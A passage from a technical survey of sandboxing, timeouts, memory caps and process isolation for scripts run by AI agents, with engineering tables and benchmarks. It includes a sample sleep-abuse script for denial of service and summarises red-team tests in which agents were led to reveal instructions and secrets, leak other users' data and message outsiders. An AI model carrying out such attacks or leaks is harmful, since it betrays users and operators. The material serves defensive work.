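A time limit may also exclude most of the time that passes during a call. Monty's execution clock pauses while a script sleeps or waits for a host function. This is reasonable, since a script shouldn't be stopped because a database is slow, and a one-second limit on execution can still catch an endless loop. AWS Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, similarly lets a program save its progress, exit and resume later without counting the wait as execution time.

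According to OpenClaw's *Code Mode tool surface*, OpenClaw pauses both the program's time limit and the agent's while someone decides whether to approve a command. The program then continues with the time it had left. Without the pause, OpenClaw would suspend a program whenever its user took longer than the default ten-second limit to decide, and the model would have to make further calls to resume it.

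But a script can abuse a paused clock. Suppose a developer gives Monty scripts one second of execution time, leaves the other settings at their defaults, and runs this:

```python
import time
for attempt in range(1000):
    time.sleep(60)
```

Monty cuts each sleep to ten seconds. Each one uses up a suspension, which is a pause in which the script hands control to the host, and a session gets 1,000 suspensions. By default there is no limit on total sleep. The script can therefore last

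1,000 × 10 seconds = 10,000 seconds = 2 hours 46 minutes 40 seconds,

while its execution clock records only the brief moments between sleeps. One more sleep would end the script with an error it can't catch. The total applies to sleeps that follow one another, since a script can also start several that overlap.

Sleeping uses almost no processor time, but it can still deny service. According to Pydantic, Monty's ordinary Python version waits on the thread that called it. If that is the agent's only thread, the agent stops responding for almost three hours. The one-second limit still works as documented, but it guarantees availability only for the resource that its clock measures.

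Host functions can make the wait even longer, because Monty doesn't cap how long one may take. A thousand one-minute calls take 16 hours and 40 minutes. A hostile script can also use the wait to look for an opportunity. If it has a host function that reads a folder, it can check for new files every ten seconds. Each round uses two suspensions, one for the sleep and one for the check, so the script can keep checking for about 83 minutes.

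The real-time deadline, `request_timeout`, doesn't prevent any of this by itself, because it restarts each time the host responds. Pydantic provides a separate setting, `max_total_sleep_secs`, that caps total sleep time. With a value of 30, Monty allows three ten-second sleeps and blocks the fourth. For slow host functions, the developer needs a deadline in the host that covers the whole call and never pauses. Ada's 65-second limit works this way within each run, and a separate five-second limit stops endless loops.

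The suspension count is one of the few Monty limits that doesn't restart with each new piece of code. Once a session has used its 1,000 suspensions, any later code ends the first time it tries to pause. But saving and restoring the session resets the count to zero, so a host that restores sessions should keep its own count.

### Work that stops halfway

A time limit can also cause harm by stopping legitimate work partway through. Suppose a script called `notify-customers` emails 100 people, one every half second, which takes 50 seconds. A 30-second limit stops it after 60 emails. A shorter limit would make such interruptions more common without preventing the harm that a script can do quickly.

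Pydantic warns that execution in Monty "is not transactional", which means that a script that fails partway can leave some of its changes in place. The same is true of most scripts that act on the outside world. OpenClaw tells its agents to assume that a failed program may have done something. A tool call can fail after earlier ones have taken effect, and an outside operation that ignores cancellation may finish after the program that started it has ended. An expired identifier for a paused program "is not evidence that earlier actions had no effect".

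Even a careful script may lose its record of what it did when it times out. OpenClaw's Code Mode gives programs a small store for notes that later programs can read. According to OpenClaw, it saves a program's notes only if the program completes, and discards them after a timeout. If `notify-customers` kept its list of finished emails there, a timeout would erase the list after those emails had been sent, and the next run would start again with the first customer. Gumloop scripts lose variables in the same way, because the platform saves them in a final step that a timed-out script never reaches. A script that needs to resume should record each step somewhere that saves it immediately, such as a database outside the framework.

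A timeout may also damage the interpreter's own data, so Pydantic advises developers to discard a Monty session after one. For example, Monty counts the references to each object to decide when to free memory, and a timeout may leave those counts wrong. Exceeding the suspension limit is less harmful because Monty stops at a point where its data is consistent.

### Retrying after a timeout

Retrying is the obvious response to a timeout, and it can repeat whatever the first attempt did, even after a hard kill. If `create-issue` sends its request after 29 seconds and the server kills it at 30, GitHub may still create the issue, and a retry could create a duplicate.

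GitHub's draft leaves retries to the caller and requires each execution error to include a `recoverable` field. The field is true if the same call might succeed next time, but it doesn't indicate whether the first attempt took effect. The draft's example of a timeout error leaves the field out.

The recommended wait between attempts starts at a quarter of a second and doubles each time, up to five seconds. With three attempts, a tool with a 30-second limit can keep the caller waiting for a little over 90 seconds, and 200 such calls can take five hours, compared with 100 minutes without retries.

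Monty also checks the time when a script finishes, so the caller may get a timeout error even though the script completed its work and sent every email.

Retrying is safe if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an issue's status to "closed" is idempotent. Creating an issue or sending an email isn't, but a service can make it so by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label for the intended action:

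```
first attempt:   create_issue(title, key="task-12-step-3")
                 the service creates issue 41, then the tool times out

second attempt:  create_issue(title, key="task-12-step-3")
                 the service recognizes the key and returns issue 41
```

The key has to stay the same across attempts, because if the script generates a random key on each run, the service treats every attempt as a new action. It is best for the host to create the key, since the model may write a different one when it repeats a call. If the service doesn't support keys, the script can search for a matching issue before it creates one, although this fails if the first request is still in progress.

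Some frameworks avoid automatic repeats. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doesn't rerun a model request that breaks off after a completed tool call, because a rerun could carry out the same calls twice. Instead, it runs the calls the model had finished writing and continues from their results. OpenClaw replays a program after a restart only if every tool in it is safe to repeat, and it excludes tools that write files or run shell commands.

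These rules cover repeats by the framework, but the model can also repeat a call. Gumloop notes that an agent typically tries a different approach after a timeout, and if the task is to notify customers, the new approach may well start by emailing the first 60 again. An error that reads only "the tool timed out" does little to prompt the model to check first. A better message would add that the action may have taken effect and name a tool for checking.

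## What do limits on memory, calls and processes add?

A time limit doesn't restrict memory use, so a script can use up a machine's memory well before its time runs out. Frameworks therefore add other caps, such as limits on memory, output, recursion, calls and processes.

### Why a time limit doesn't limit memory

Suppose a script on a laptop can fill 4 gigabytes of memory per second, which is an assumed round number and not a measurement. A 30-second time limit would allow it to fill 120 gigabytes, but a laptop with 16 gigabytes would run out after four seconds. To enforce Code Mode's default memory limit of 64 mebibytes by time alone, OpenClaw would have to stop a program after about 17 milliseconds, which is too short for a single web request.

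A cap on instructions doesn't help much either, because a few instructions can request a great deal of memory:

```python
text = "x"
while True:
    text = text + text
```

The text doubles on each pass, so it reaches one gibibyte after 30 passes and 16 gibibytes after 34. At about five instructions per pass, 34 passes take roughly 170 instructions. An interpreter that reads the clock every 256 instructions, as Monty does, might not check the time before then. The interpreter needs to check sizes instead. JustBash, a simulated shell for the Elixir language, has functions that check how large a joined text would be before building it.

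When a machine runs out of memory, the kernel kills a process to free some. If the script runs in the host's process, killing that process may also stop the agent.

### How Monty counts memory

Monty limits memory only if the developer sets `max_memory`. To enforce the limit, it counts the bytes that its child process requests from the allocator, the part of a program that hands out memory.

The operating system measures resident memory, the physical memory a process occupies. This is usually somewhat more than Monty's count because the allocator keeps records and leaves gaps between blocks, and because the process holds memory that never went through the allocator, such as its program code and thread stacks. Pydantic advises developers to leave some headroom and to set an operating system limit on the whole process.

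Monty enforces `max_memory` with three kinds of check:

```
between instructions:      if bytes_in_use > max_memory:
                               stop the script with an error

before a large operation:  if the result would not fit:
                               stop the script with an error

at each allocation:        if bytes_in_use > hard_ceiling:
                               end the process
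```

The configured limit is soft because Monty checks the count only occasionally, so a script can exceed it between checks. The hard ceiling is a few mebibytes higher, which leaves room to produce an error message. A script that crosses the soft limit gets an error it can't catch, but the child process survives. If the script exceeds the hard ceiling before the next check, the process ends and the session is lost.

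The size estimates make such jumps less common. The expression `'x' * 10**12` would create a string of a trillion characters, and Monty can calculate that size and reject the operation before allocating any memory for it. It makes these estimates for results above 100 kilobytes. Some operations, such as a text search that collects several pieces from each match, have no reliable estimate, so a large enough input can still push the process over the ceiling.

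Developers who run Monty directly from Rust have to install its special allocator and set the hard ceiling themselves. According to Pydantic, without that allocator the memory count is always zero, and Monty does not enforce the limit and gives no warning. A developer can check whether the limit works by setting a small one and running a script that should exceed it.

### Copies, sessions and the host's own memory

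A script can also exceed the memory limit when it returns a value or passes one to a host function, because the child process briefly holds three versions of that value: the script's own value, a converted form and the encoded message. The largest single value a script can send this way is therefore about a third of `max_memory`. With a limit of 30 megabytes, a script can build a text of 15 megabytes, but returning it takes about 45 megabytes and kills the process. A developer who expects results of 15 megabytes needs a limit above 45 megabytes.

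The memory limit applies to one session, but the allocator counts memory for the whole child process, which may serve many sessions in turn. Monty therefore measures from the lowest level the process has ever reached, with an allowance for some shared setup. Memory left behind by earlier sessions reduces the room for later ones, so a slow leak doesn't raise the limit, and Monty eventually replaces the process. The limit still applies to each process separately, so a server with 20 processes and a limit of 100 megabytes needs over 2 gigabytes for them. Pydantic recommends capping the number of processes as well.

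Memory used by the host doesn't count toward `max_memory`. Pydantic sets separate caps for some of it, including 10 mebibytes for printed output and 50 megabytes for simulated files held in memory. The host also keeps every object it shares with a session until the session ends. If a host function loads a 5-gigabyte file to return one line of it, the script's memory count barely changes, but the host may run out of memory. Whoever writes the function has to limit its input.

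OpenClaw's Code Mode has similar gaps. OpenClaw warns that its settings "are not total Gateway RSS limits" (RSS is resident memory), because worker threads and tool results also use memory. With the default Node executor, the limit is a best-effort budget for the JavaScript heap, which holds ordinary objects. It excludes external buffers, which programs commonly use for images and other binary data, so a program can hold much more than 64 mebibytes without reaching the limit.

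Total memory use also depends on the number of programs. OpenClaw keeps up to 64 paused programs in one process. The Node executor leaves each of them in memory, so at the default limit their heaps could add up to 4 gibibytes. QuickJS saves each paused program as a snapshot of at most 10 mebibytes by default, or 640 mebibytes for all 64. On a small server, paused programs could still use up the memory even if the operator keeps the default per-program limit.

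### Soft and hard limits in GraalVM

Oracle's GraalVM runs programs in several languages, and Java developers can use it to run other people's JavaScript inside their own applications. GraalVM's *Sandboxing* describes several levels of restriction. The strictest, meant for untrusted code, requires both a soft and a hard memory limit.

The soft limit covers the objects a script keeps in memory. By default, a separate thread checks every 10 milliseconds how much the script has allocated, and if the total looks high, GraalVM calculates how much of it is still in use. A script allocating 4 gigabytes per second can add 40 megabytes between checks, and more while the calculation runs. GraalVM's documentation warns that this limit won't prevent out-of-memory errors. Like Monty's limit, it doesn't count memory that host functions allocate.

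The hard limit is the size of a separate heap, which GraalVM calls an isolate. In GraalVM's example, the soft limit is 128 megabytes and the isolate's size is 1,024 megabytes. A script that exceeds the soft limit can fill the isolate but not the host's heap. But if several scripts share an isolate, one can use up the memory the others need, so developers should put customers who don't trust one another in separate isolates.

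GraalVM can also measure a normal run to help developers choose limits. In its example, a Python program used 12 megabytes, seven seconds of CPU time and about 9.4 million statements. The suggested command-line settings match these figures, but those for Java code allow only 2 megabytes, 10 milliseconds and 1,000 statements, which would stop the same program almost immediately. Developers should therefore set limits somewhat above the measured values.

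### Caps on output, recursion, calls and instructions

A script that prints in an endless loop can fill the host's memory, because the host collects the output. Bashkit now caps output at 10 megabytes, while Docs.rs' *ExecutionLimits*, the reference page for an earlier version, lists 1 mebibyte. OpenClaw allows 64 kibibytes by default. GraalVM requires a cap for untrusted code, and its example sets the cap at 32 bytes. These caps prevent a script from flooding the host with output, but they don't prevent it from leaking secrets, since even 32 bytes can hold a 256-bit encryption key.

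Unlimited recursion can overflow the stack and crash the whole process. Bashkit stops a script at 100 nested function calls and Monty at 1,000 by default. Monty also sets a lower limit for callbacks that use the native stack, such as a function a script supplies for sorting a list.

A recursion cap works only if the stack has room for the permitted depth. In Monty's WebAssembly version, which has a one-mebibyte stack, comparing or printing a structure with about 950 levels can crash the interpreter before it reaches the cap of 1,000. Pydantic notes that lowering the cap avoids this. To limit stack use, GraalVM offers an optional cap on unfinished calls and, for untrusted code, requires a cap on how deeply a function's code can be nested.

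**Calls in progress.** A script that starts 10,000 web requests at once could exhaust the host's network connections or overload the service it contacts. By default, OpenClaw runs 16 calls at a time and lets 128 more wait. It rejects a batch of more than 144 calls without running any of them. A program can still make far more than 144 calls in total if it waits for each one to finish. Monty's suspension budget does limit the total number of calls in a session.

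A cap on the number of steps a script can run stops endless loops without needing a clock. Wasmtime's fuel works this way, and Bashkit counts commands and passes through loops. The earlier version of Bashkit capped each loop at 10,000 passes and all loops together at 1,000,000. The second cap is for nested loops, because a loop of 10,000 passes inside another of 10,000 makes 100 million passes without either loop exceeding its own cap.

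An instruction cap needs a time limit alongside it because a long built-in operation can count as a single step. The GraalVM documentation includes this warning for JavaScript's sort.

An interpreter can also use too many resources while parsing a script, before running it. Bashkit separately limits parsing to five seconds, 100,000 operations and 100 levels of nesting. It also caps the simulated file system at 100 megabytes and 10,000 files, which protects against zip bombs, small compressed files that expand enormously. Neither of Bashkit's two lists of limits includes a cap on total memory, so an operator who wants one should set it through the operating system.

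### Limits on a process

The kernel can limit a process without relying on an interpreter's own count. On Linux, the host can start a child process with a set of resource limits, which Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)* describes. Three of them are useful for scripts:

- **CPU seconds.** At the soft limit, the kernel sends the process a warning signal, which ends it by default. A process can catch the signal and carry on, but the kernel kills it at the hard limit.
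- **Address space.** This caps the range of memory addresses a process can reserve, whether or not it uses them. Requests beyond the cap fail. Some language runtimes reserve far more than they use, so a tight cap may stop them from starting.
- **Number of processes.** The kernel refuses to start another process when the user already has too many. It counts everything that user is running, including programs that have nothing to do with the agent, and it doesn't apply the limit to root, the administrator account.

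Linux still accepts a limit on resident memory as well as one on address space, but the resident memory limit has had no effect since the early 2000s.

Child processes inherit these limits, and an ordinary process can't raise its hard limits. But each child gets its own allowance of memory and CPU time. If a script limited to 1 gigabyte of memory and 10 seconds of CPU time starts eight helpers, the nine processes can together use 9 gigabytes and 90 seconds. Only the limit on the number of processes applies to all of the user's processes together.

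### Limits on a group of processes

Linux control groups make many processes share one limit instead of giving each its own allowance. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes the current version. Every new process starts in its parent's group, so the script and its eight helpers would share the same gigabyte.

The hard memory limit, `memory.max`, covers more than an interpreter can count, including cached file data, network buffers and some of the kernel's records about the group. When the group reaches the limit, the kernel tries to free memory and, if that fails, kills a process in the group. By default it may kill one helper and leave the others running without it, but an operator can have it kill the whole group instead. A softer setting, `memory.high`, only slows the processes down, which gives another program time to intervene. Heo notes that usage can briefly exceed even the hard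 limit and describes the accounting as "not completely water-tight", though it tracks all the major kinds of memory.

The CPU limit, `cpu.max`, is a rate. A setting of `50000 100000` gives the group 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100, or half of one core. This keeps other programs responsive, but an endless loop still runs forever at half speed, so the host also needs a time limit.

The process limit, `pids.max`, is meant to contain fork bombs, which are programs that keep starting copies of themselves. A fork bomb can use up the system's process numbers before it uses much memory. The limit counts both processes and threads, but only those in the group, so the user's browser doesn't count toward it.

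The host should put a process in its group before the script begins. If the host moves the process later, the memory it has already used still counts toward the old group. A Monty child process that serves many sessions stays in one group, so the group limits the process as a whole, and Monty still has to separate one session's memory from another's.

### Why the kernel can't single out a script

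None of these limits can apply to just one script inside the host process. All threads in a process share its resource limits and memory, and the kernel does not record which function requested which part of the memory. An earlier version of control groups let operators put threads of one process into different groups, but according to manpath.be's copy of the Linux manual page *cgroups(7)*, this "made no sense for the memory controller".

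Operators can still apply the CPU and process limits to single threads. If a script has its own worker thread, an operator could slow that thread down. This would also slow any host code that runs on the thread, and it wouldn't limit memory use.

If an operator puts the whole agent in a control group limited to 2 gigabytes of memory and an in-process script uses it all, the kernel protects the rest of the machine by killing the agent. With an address-space limit, the next request for memory fails, and that request may come from the host instead of the script. To limit one script through the kernel, the host must run it in its own process. A runtime that gives the script a separate heap, as GraalVM does, can at least limit the script's memory inside the host process.

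### The limits compared

Every limit in the table caps how much of a resource a script can use. A malicious `count-words` can stay within all of them while sending a contract to a stranger, because that takes only one process, a fraction of a second and perhaps a few megabytes. One component of control groups does control whether processes may use device files, such as those for disks, but it isn't in the table because it doesn't cap an amount.

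| Limit | What it bounds | When the bound holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-call time limit | The length of one call | The host can stop the script, and the clock keeps running | Memory use and repeated calls |
| Memory limit in Monty | Bytes that one session requests | Monty's allocator is in place and can end the process | Memory in the host, and the total across processes |
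| Separate heap in GraalVM | Memory for all scripts in one isolate | Scripts that could harm one another have separate isolates | Memory that host functions use |
| Output cap | Bytes that a script prints | All output passes through the cap | What the output contains |
| Recursion cap | Depth of unfinished calls | The stack has room for that depth | Endless loops and other memory use |
| Cap on calls in progress | Calls running or waiting at once | Every call goes through the host's queue | The total number of calls |
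| Instruction cap | Steps that a script takes | Each step does a limited amount of work | Long built-in operations and waiting |
| CPU seconds per process | Processor time of one process | The host sets a hard limit the script can't raise | Time spent waiting, and the time of child processes |
| Address space per process | Memory addresses that one process reserves | The process can't raise the limit | Separate allowances for child processes |
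| Process count per user | Processes and threads under one account | The script doesn't run as root | The memory and time each process uses |
| Control group memory | Memory of all processes in the group | The script starts inside the group | Brief overruns, and which process the kernel kills |
| Control group CPU | Processor time in each period | The kernel schedules the processes normally | Total processor time |
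| Control group process count | Processes and threads in the group | New processes start inside the group | The memory and time each process uses |

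## What does isolation outside the process add, and what does it cost?

Moving a script out of the host's process gives it separate memory and lets the host kill it. Some arrangements also restrict the script's access to files and the network in ways it can't switch off, but a plain child process adds no such restrictions.

### A child process keeps the user's access

An ordinary child process runs under the user's account, so a malicious `count-words` running in one can still open the contract and send it to a stranger. Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives*, which compares Monty with other ways of running model-written code, rates the security of ordinary Python as "non-existent" both inside the application and in a child process.

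The host can have the kernel restrict the child. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, present a Linux tool for this that needs no administrator rights. It prepares each script in four steps:

1. Sandlock creates a child process.
2. The child gives up access to most files and network ports through Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process restrict itself.
3. The child installs a filter on its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel. The filter rejects some calls and passes others to a supervisor, a part of Sandlock that runs outside the child.
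4. Once the supervisor is ready, the child starts the script.

After that, the kernel enforces the fixed rules by itself. The supervisor decides only cases that depend on details, such as which server a script tries to reach. For `count-words`, the operator could allow access only to the folders that hold Python, so the script couldn't open the contract or contact anyone.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the startup time of a small program, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to start the same program. Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file and contacting an unlisted server, and all ten gave the result the policy required. The checks confirm that the rules work, but they didn't test whether an attacker could get around them.

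An operator can also use Sandlock to split a job between two processes. One reads a private file without network access and passes its output to the other, which can use the network but can't open the file. Sandlock doesn't control what the first process passes on, so a hostile process could still hide the file's contents in its output.

A script confined this way still shares the kernel and the user account with the host. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the attacks Sandlock should withstand, and they recommend a small virtual machine for servers where hostile customers share hardware. Sandlock's memory limit is also weaker than a control group's, because the supervisor counts the memory a script requests and can miss some kinds of growth.

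### Containers and user-space kernels

With a container, the operator can hide the contract from the script and turn off the script's network access. But as *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) explains, programs in a container run directly on the host's kernel. Every system call from the script reaches the kernel that protects the host, so one flaw in that kernel could let the script escape the container.

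gVisor, an open-source project from Google, reduces this exposure with a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that does most of a kernel's work for the container. When a script in gVisor tries to open a file, the request goes to a component called Sentry, which handles most system calls itself. If the request needs a real file, another component, Gofer, passes it to the host. A script would normally have to exploit a flaw in Sentry before it could attack the host's kernel.

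gVisor still relies on the host's kernel for some operations, so *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks its isolation below that of Kata Containers, which puts each container in a small virtual machine. *Nanvix* (2026), which presents an operating system for short cloud programs, groups gVisor with containers because applications share one kernel in both.

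*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports how much gVisor slowed a healthcare company's agents. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading files in sequence was about 20 to 40% slower. Users would hardly notice the network delay because the language models took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, but a script that reads large files would slow down more noticeably.

### Small virtual machines

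A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a script that exploits a kernel flaw takes over that kernel and not the host's. *SideKernel* (2026) presents a sandbox for coding agents on macOS that relies on this separation. To reach the host, an attacker would also have to escape from the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine. The script and the host still share that monitor, the hardware, and any folder or network connection the operator grants.

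A monitor with fewer features has fewer places for a flaw. Firecracker, a monitor Amazon built for AWS Lambda, runs small virtual machines called microVMs. It gives them network and disk devices but leaves out USB, graphics processors and other hardware that short programs rarely need. According to *Firecracker* (2020), a microVM boots in about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the request that starts it. The monitor adds about 3 megabytes of memory per microVM, compared with 131 for QEMU, a general-purpose alternative.

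Each microVM also needs memory for its own kernel and programs, and AWS gives a default of 128 mebibytes. At that default, twenty microVMs could use up to 2.5 gibibytes. Twenty idle Monty child processes, at about 2 megabytes each, need about 40 megabytes.

Much of a virtual machine's overhead comes from the operating system inside it. Nanvix replaces Linux with a 1.3-mebibyte kernel and can start a virtual machine in about 3.5 milliseconds if the program only needs to read input and write output. Even these small machines use more memory than processes. In the Nanvix tests, one gibibyte held 3.5 times as many plain processes as minimal virtual machines running the same program. Adding Nanvix's operating system to each virtual machine reduced the number that fit by a similar factor again.

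### How long a sandbox takes to start

According to the podcast Talk Python, an embedded Monty interpreter takes about 6 microseconds to start the first time and under 1 microsecond after that. Other arrangements took longer in Pydantic's tests from September 2026. In the table below, the middle column gives the time to get a new sandbox and the result of `1 + 1`, and the last column gives the time to run ten short commands in a sandbox that is already running.

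| Where the code runs | New sandbox | Ten commands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Python in the host process | 0.1 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Monty in a waiting child process | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Standard Python in WebAssembly | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Ordinary Python in a new child process | 30 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker container | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Hosted sandbox from the company Daytona | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |

Pydantic sells a server for Monty, so it has an interest in the comparison. Most of the start-up times come from a single measurement on one Mac. The last column also favors Monty because Monty keeps variables between commands. In Docker, for example, each command started a fresh Python program, so Pydantic reran all the earlier commands each time.

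Monty took more than 100 times as long to start outside the host process, but its start time of 0.8 milliseconds is still under 0.2% of the fastest model response in the healthcare deployment. Docker's 195 milliseconds would add between 6.5% and 39% to a response, which is acceptable for one script per response but adds up for an agent that runs dozens of short scripts a minute. Docker probably spends much of that time managing containers, because runc, the program it uses to start them, took only 52 to 65 milliseconds in *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026).

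Real programs also have to load libraries, which can take far longer than starting the sandbox. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, found that a container whose files weren't yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to get ready with three large Python libraries, including 15 seconds to download and unpack them. With the files already there, importing one of the libraries took 1 to 7.3 seconds. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with the library already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

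Larger snapshots take longer to restore. In the Readie tests, the time in seconds was roughly

0.32 + 0.0031 × size in megabytes,

so a 100-megabyte snapshot takes about 0.63 seconds. An operator also has to guess which libraries to include. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded agent sessions, the agent needed new libraries after its first step. Readie therefore keeps several small snapshots and picks the one that should get each script ready soonest.

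Published timings for hosted sandboxes conflict. Daytona advertises sandbox creation in under 90 milliseconds, but Pydantic measured 0.5 to 1.1 seconds even from cloud machines, before the first command ran. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), who all work for Daytona, reports that a hosted sandbox started faster than a single container and up to 110 times faster than a cloud virtual machine. On a realistic coding task, the gap between the hosted sandbox and the virtual machine shrank to 1.9 times.

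Each company's results favor its own kind of product, so operators should run their own tests and look at the slowest starts as well as the typical ones. Alchemy (2026), which makes a deployment tool, found that a trivial program typically started in 1.7 seconds in a Cloudflare container and 3.1 seconds in a hosted AWS microVM. But one Cloudflare start in 20 took at least about 24 seconds, while the slowest AWS start took 5.4 seconds.

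### Monty's pool of worker processes

Monty starts quickly because the application creates a pool of child processes, called workers, in advance. A new session uses a worker that is already running, and the pool replaces any worker that crashes or that the host kills.

The host treats a worker's replies as possibly hostile because an attacker may have taken over the worker. It rejects any message larger than 256 mebibytes. A smaller message can still expand when the host decodes it, since an empty value takes about 4 bytes in the message and 88 in the host's memory, so the host also stops decoding any message whose contents would take up more than 1 gibibyte of memory.

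Monty scripts can't start other programs, and the pool depends on this because the host kills only the worker process at the deadline. If an attacker escaped from the interpreter and started another program, that program would keep running. An operator can stop it by running the application in a container and stopping the whole container, but that also stops the agent.

Killing a worker doesn't stop work that the host is doing for it. The host reads and writes shared folders itself, with no time limit. If a folder is on a network drive that stops responding, the session can hang indefinitely. If the developer's code cancels the session, a write or deletion may still finish afterward.

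Pydantic's guarantees for Monty do not cover remote workers that the Python package reaches through a WebSocket, a lasting network connection. Such a worker may run standard Python with no sandbox, no resource limits and full access to its machine. Pydantic tells developers to treat it as "a trusted-deployment execution surface, not a sandbox". Only the container or virtual machine around the worker then isolates it, so a developer who switches from local to remote workers should check what the remote machine runs.

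Pydantic's commercial server is a separate product that runs the same Monty workers in a container. An attacker who escapes from one of those workers reaches an empty container rather than the machine running the application.

### Solace's Secure Tool Runtime

Solace's agent platform decides where a tool runs by its kind. The model's loop and the built-in tools share one process, the Agent-Workflow Executor. Python and Go tools that customers write always run in a separate program, the Secure Tool Runtime, and operators can't change this for individual agents. A Python version of `count-words` would run as follows:

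1. The executor publishes a message with the call to the event broker, a service that passes messages between programs.
2. A worker in the Secure Tool Runtime picks up the message.
3. The worker runs the script in isolation. The tool's settings include a time limit, which is 30 seconds in Solace's example.
4. The worker sends the result back through the broker.

The script never shares memory with the model's loop, but every call must go through the broker and incur the sandbox's overhead, as Solace acknowledges.

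Where a tool runs isn't obvious from the configuration file. Solace's own tools and customers' Python tools both have the type `builtin`, and the platform looks up the tool's name to decide where to run it. An operator who assumes that every `builtin` tool runs in the same place could misjudge what a tool can reach.

Isolating a tool also doesn't remove access the operator gives it. Solace's ready-made database tool runs in the Secure Tool Runtime, but it receives the database's address and password, so it can do whatever that database account permits. Tools that Solace generates from a description of a web service run in the executor's process. By default, Solace limits each response these tools receive to 10 mebibytes so that a faulty service can't fill the agent's memory.

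### A separate policy for each call

A sandbox around a whole tool server normally applies one policy to every call, but the right policy can change between calls. For example, a user may want to publish a project on GitHub, but not after someone adds a password to one of its files. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) proposes a design that gives each call its own policy.

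Their main example is a tool called `write_file`, which saves text to a file. The researchers added code that also reports each use over the network, and left this out of the tool's description. To find such behavior, an analyzer follows the flow of data through the tool's source code without running it. It looks for library functions that affect the outside world and sums them up in a synopsis, which for this tool amounts to:

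```
path      affects a file write
content   affects a file write and a network write
```

The synopsis reveals the hidden reports, but it can't show which file a future call will write to. If the policy allowed writes only in the project's folder, the system would have to reject every call to the tool, including harmless ones.

The tool's developer can solve this by replacing the ordinary write function with a sandboxed one, which checks the actual path against a policy before it writes. The analyzer then makes another pass to confirm that every effect goes through a sandboxed function and that the tool can't alter the policy it receives. A call works like this:

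```
model:    requests write_file(path, content)
client:   compares the tool's synopsis with the user's policy
          if the policy forbids an unsandboxed effect: refuse the call
          otherwise: send the call, with a policy for this call only
tool:     the sandboxed function checks the actual path,
          then writes the file or returns an error
```

If a tool runs a shell command, the prototype holds the command's file changes in a temporary area and checks them when the command ends. It also sends the command's network requests through a proxy that allows only certain domains.

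The researchers tested three situations, each in a harmless and a harmful version. In the first, a model saved a key in a project's settings file and edited the user's shell settings, and in the harmful version it chose the wrong folder. In the second, the user worked on private code, and the harmful version of a tool secretly reported its use. In the third, the agent published a project whose settings file was harmless in one version and contained a real key in the other. They recorded sessions with two of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models and replayed them under each form of protection, so differences in the models' choices wouldn't affect the results.

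| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox policy for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox handled three of the six cases correctly, no better than with no protection. It blocked an edit to the shell settings that the user had asked for, and it couldn't distinguish private code or a real key from harmless data.

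Six cases are too few to estimate how often the combined design would fail. The researchers also supplied the correct policy for each case, so the test shows that the system can enforce a correct policy, but not that a person or a model would write one. They reported no measurements of the added running time or the work of adapting tools.

The design is also a poor fit for most scripted tools. The sandboxed functions run inside the tool's own process, so the protection depends on the analyzer finding every way to bypass them. The prototype analyzes Rust, whose strict rules make this easier. Adam and colleagues expect an analyzer for Python or JavaScript to reject more harmless calls. The full design needs special hardware to prove that the server is running the code the analyzer checked. It is meant to protect users from manipulated models and careless developers, and it does not cover attacks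 on the server's machine or its compiled programs. For a script that may be hostile, a container or virtual machine is a safer starting point.

### What isolation protected in four agents

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents, mostly with the agents' default settings. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. Five attacks tested sandboxing directly by trying to change the agent's code or settings or to extract its instructions, environment variables or stored passwords.

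| Agent | Isolation in the test | All 16 attacks | The five sandboxing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Off, the default | 16 succeeded | 5 succeeded |
| IronClaw, designed for security | WebAssembly for tools that the agent calls directly | 7 succeeded, 4 didn't apply | 1 succeeded |
| Nanobot, designed to be small | Linux sandbox, which the researchers turned on | 7 succeeded, 1 didn't apply | None succeeded |
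| NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper for OpenClaw | The whole agent in a container | 11 succeeded | 1 succeeded |

Isolation blocked most of the attacks it was meant to block. But in all four agents, one user could obtain another user's data, and an attacker could get the agent to message people outside the conversation. A container can't prevent either if the agent inside it holds both users' data and has permission to send messages. NemoClaw's container protected the agent's code and its stored passwords, but 11 attacks still succeeded.

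The choice of model mattered more for OpenClaw than for IronClaw. The main tests used the open-weight model Qwen 3.5. When Pirch and colleagues repeated them with GPT-5.5, without adapting the prompts, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded, while six still succeeded on IronClaw. The researchers expect that better prompts could overcome some of GPT-5.5's refusals, so they don't consider the model's judgment a substitute for enforced rules.

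They conclude that "isolated tool execution alone is insufficient" and that agents also need to keep users' and tools' data apart, grant fewer permissions and protect their logs from tampering. They reported the weaknesses to the developers of all four agents.

### Data that leaves the sandbox

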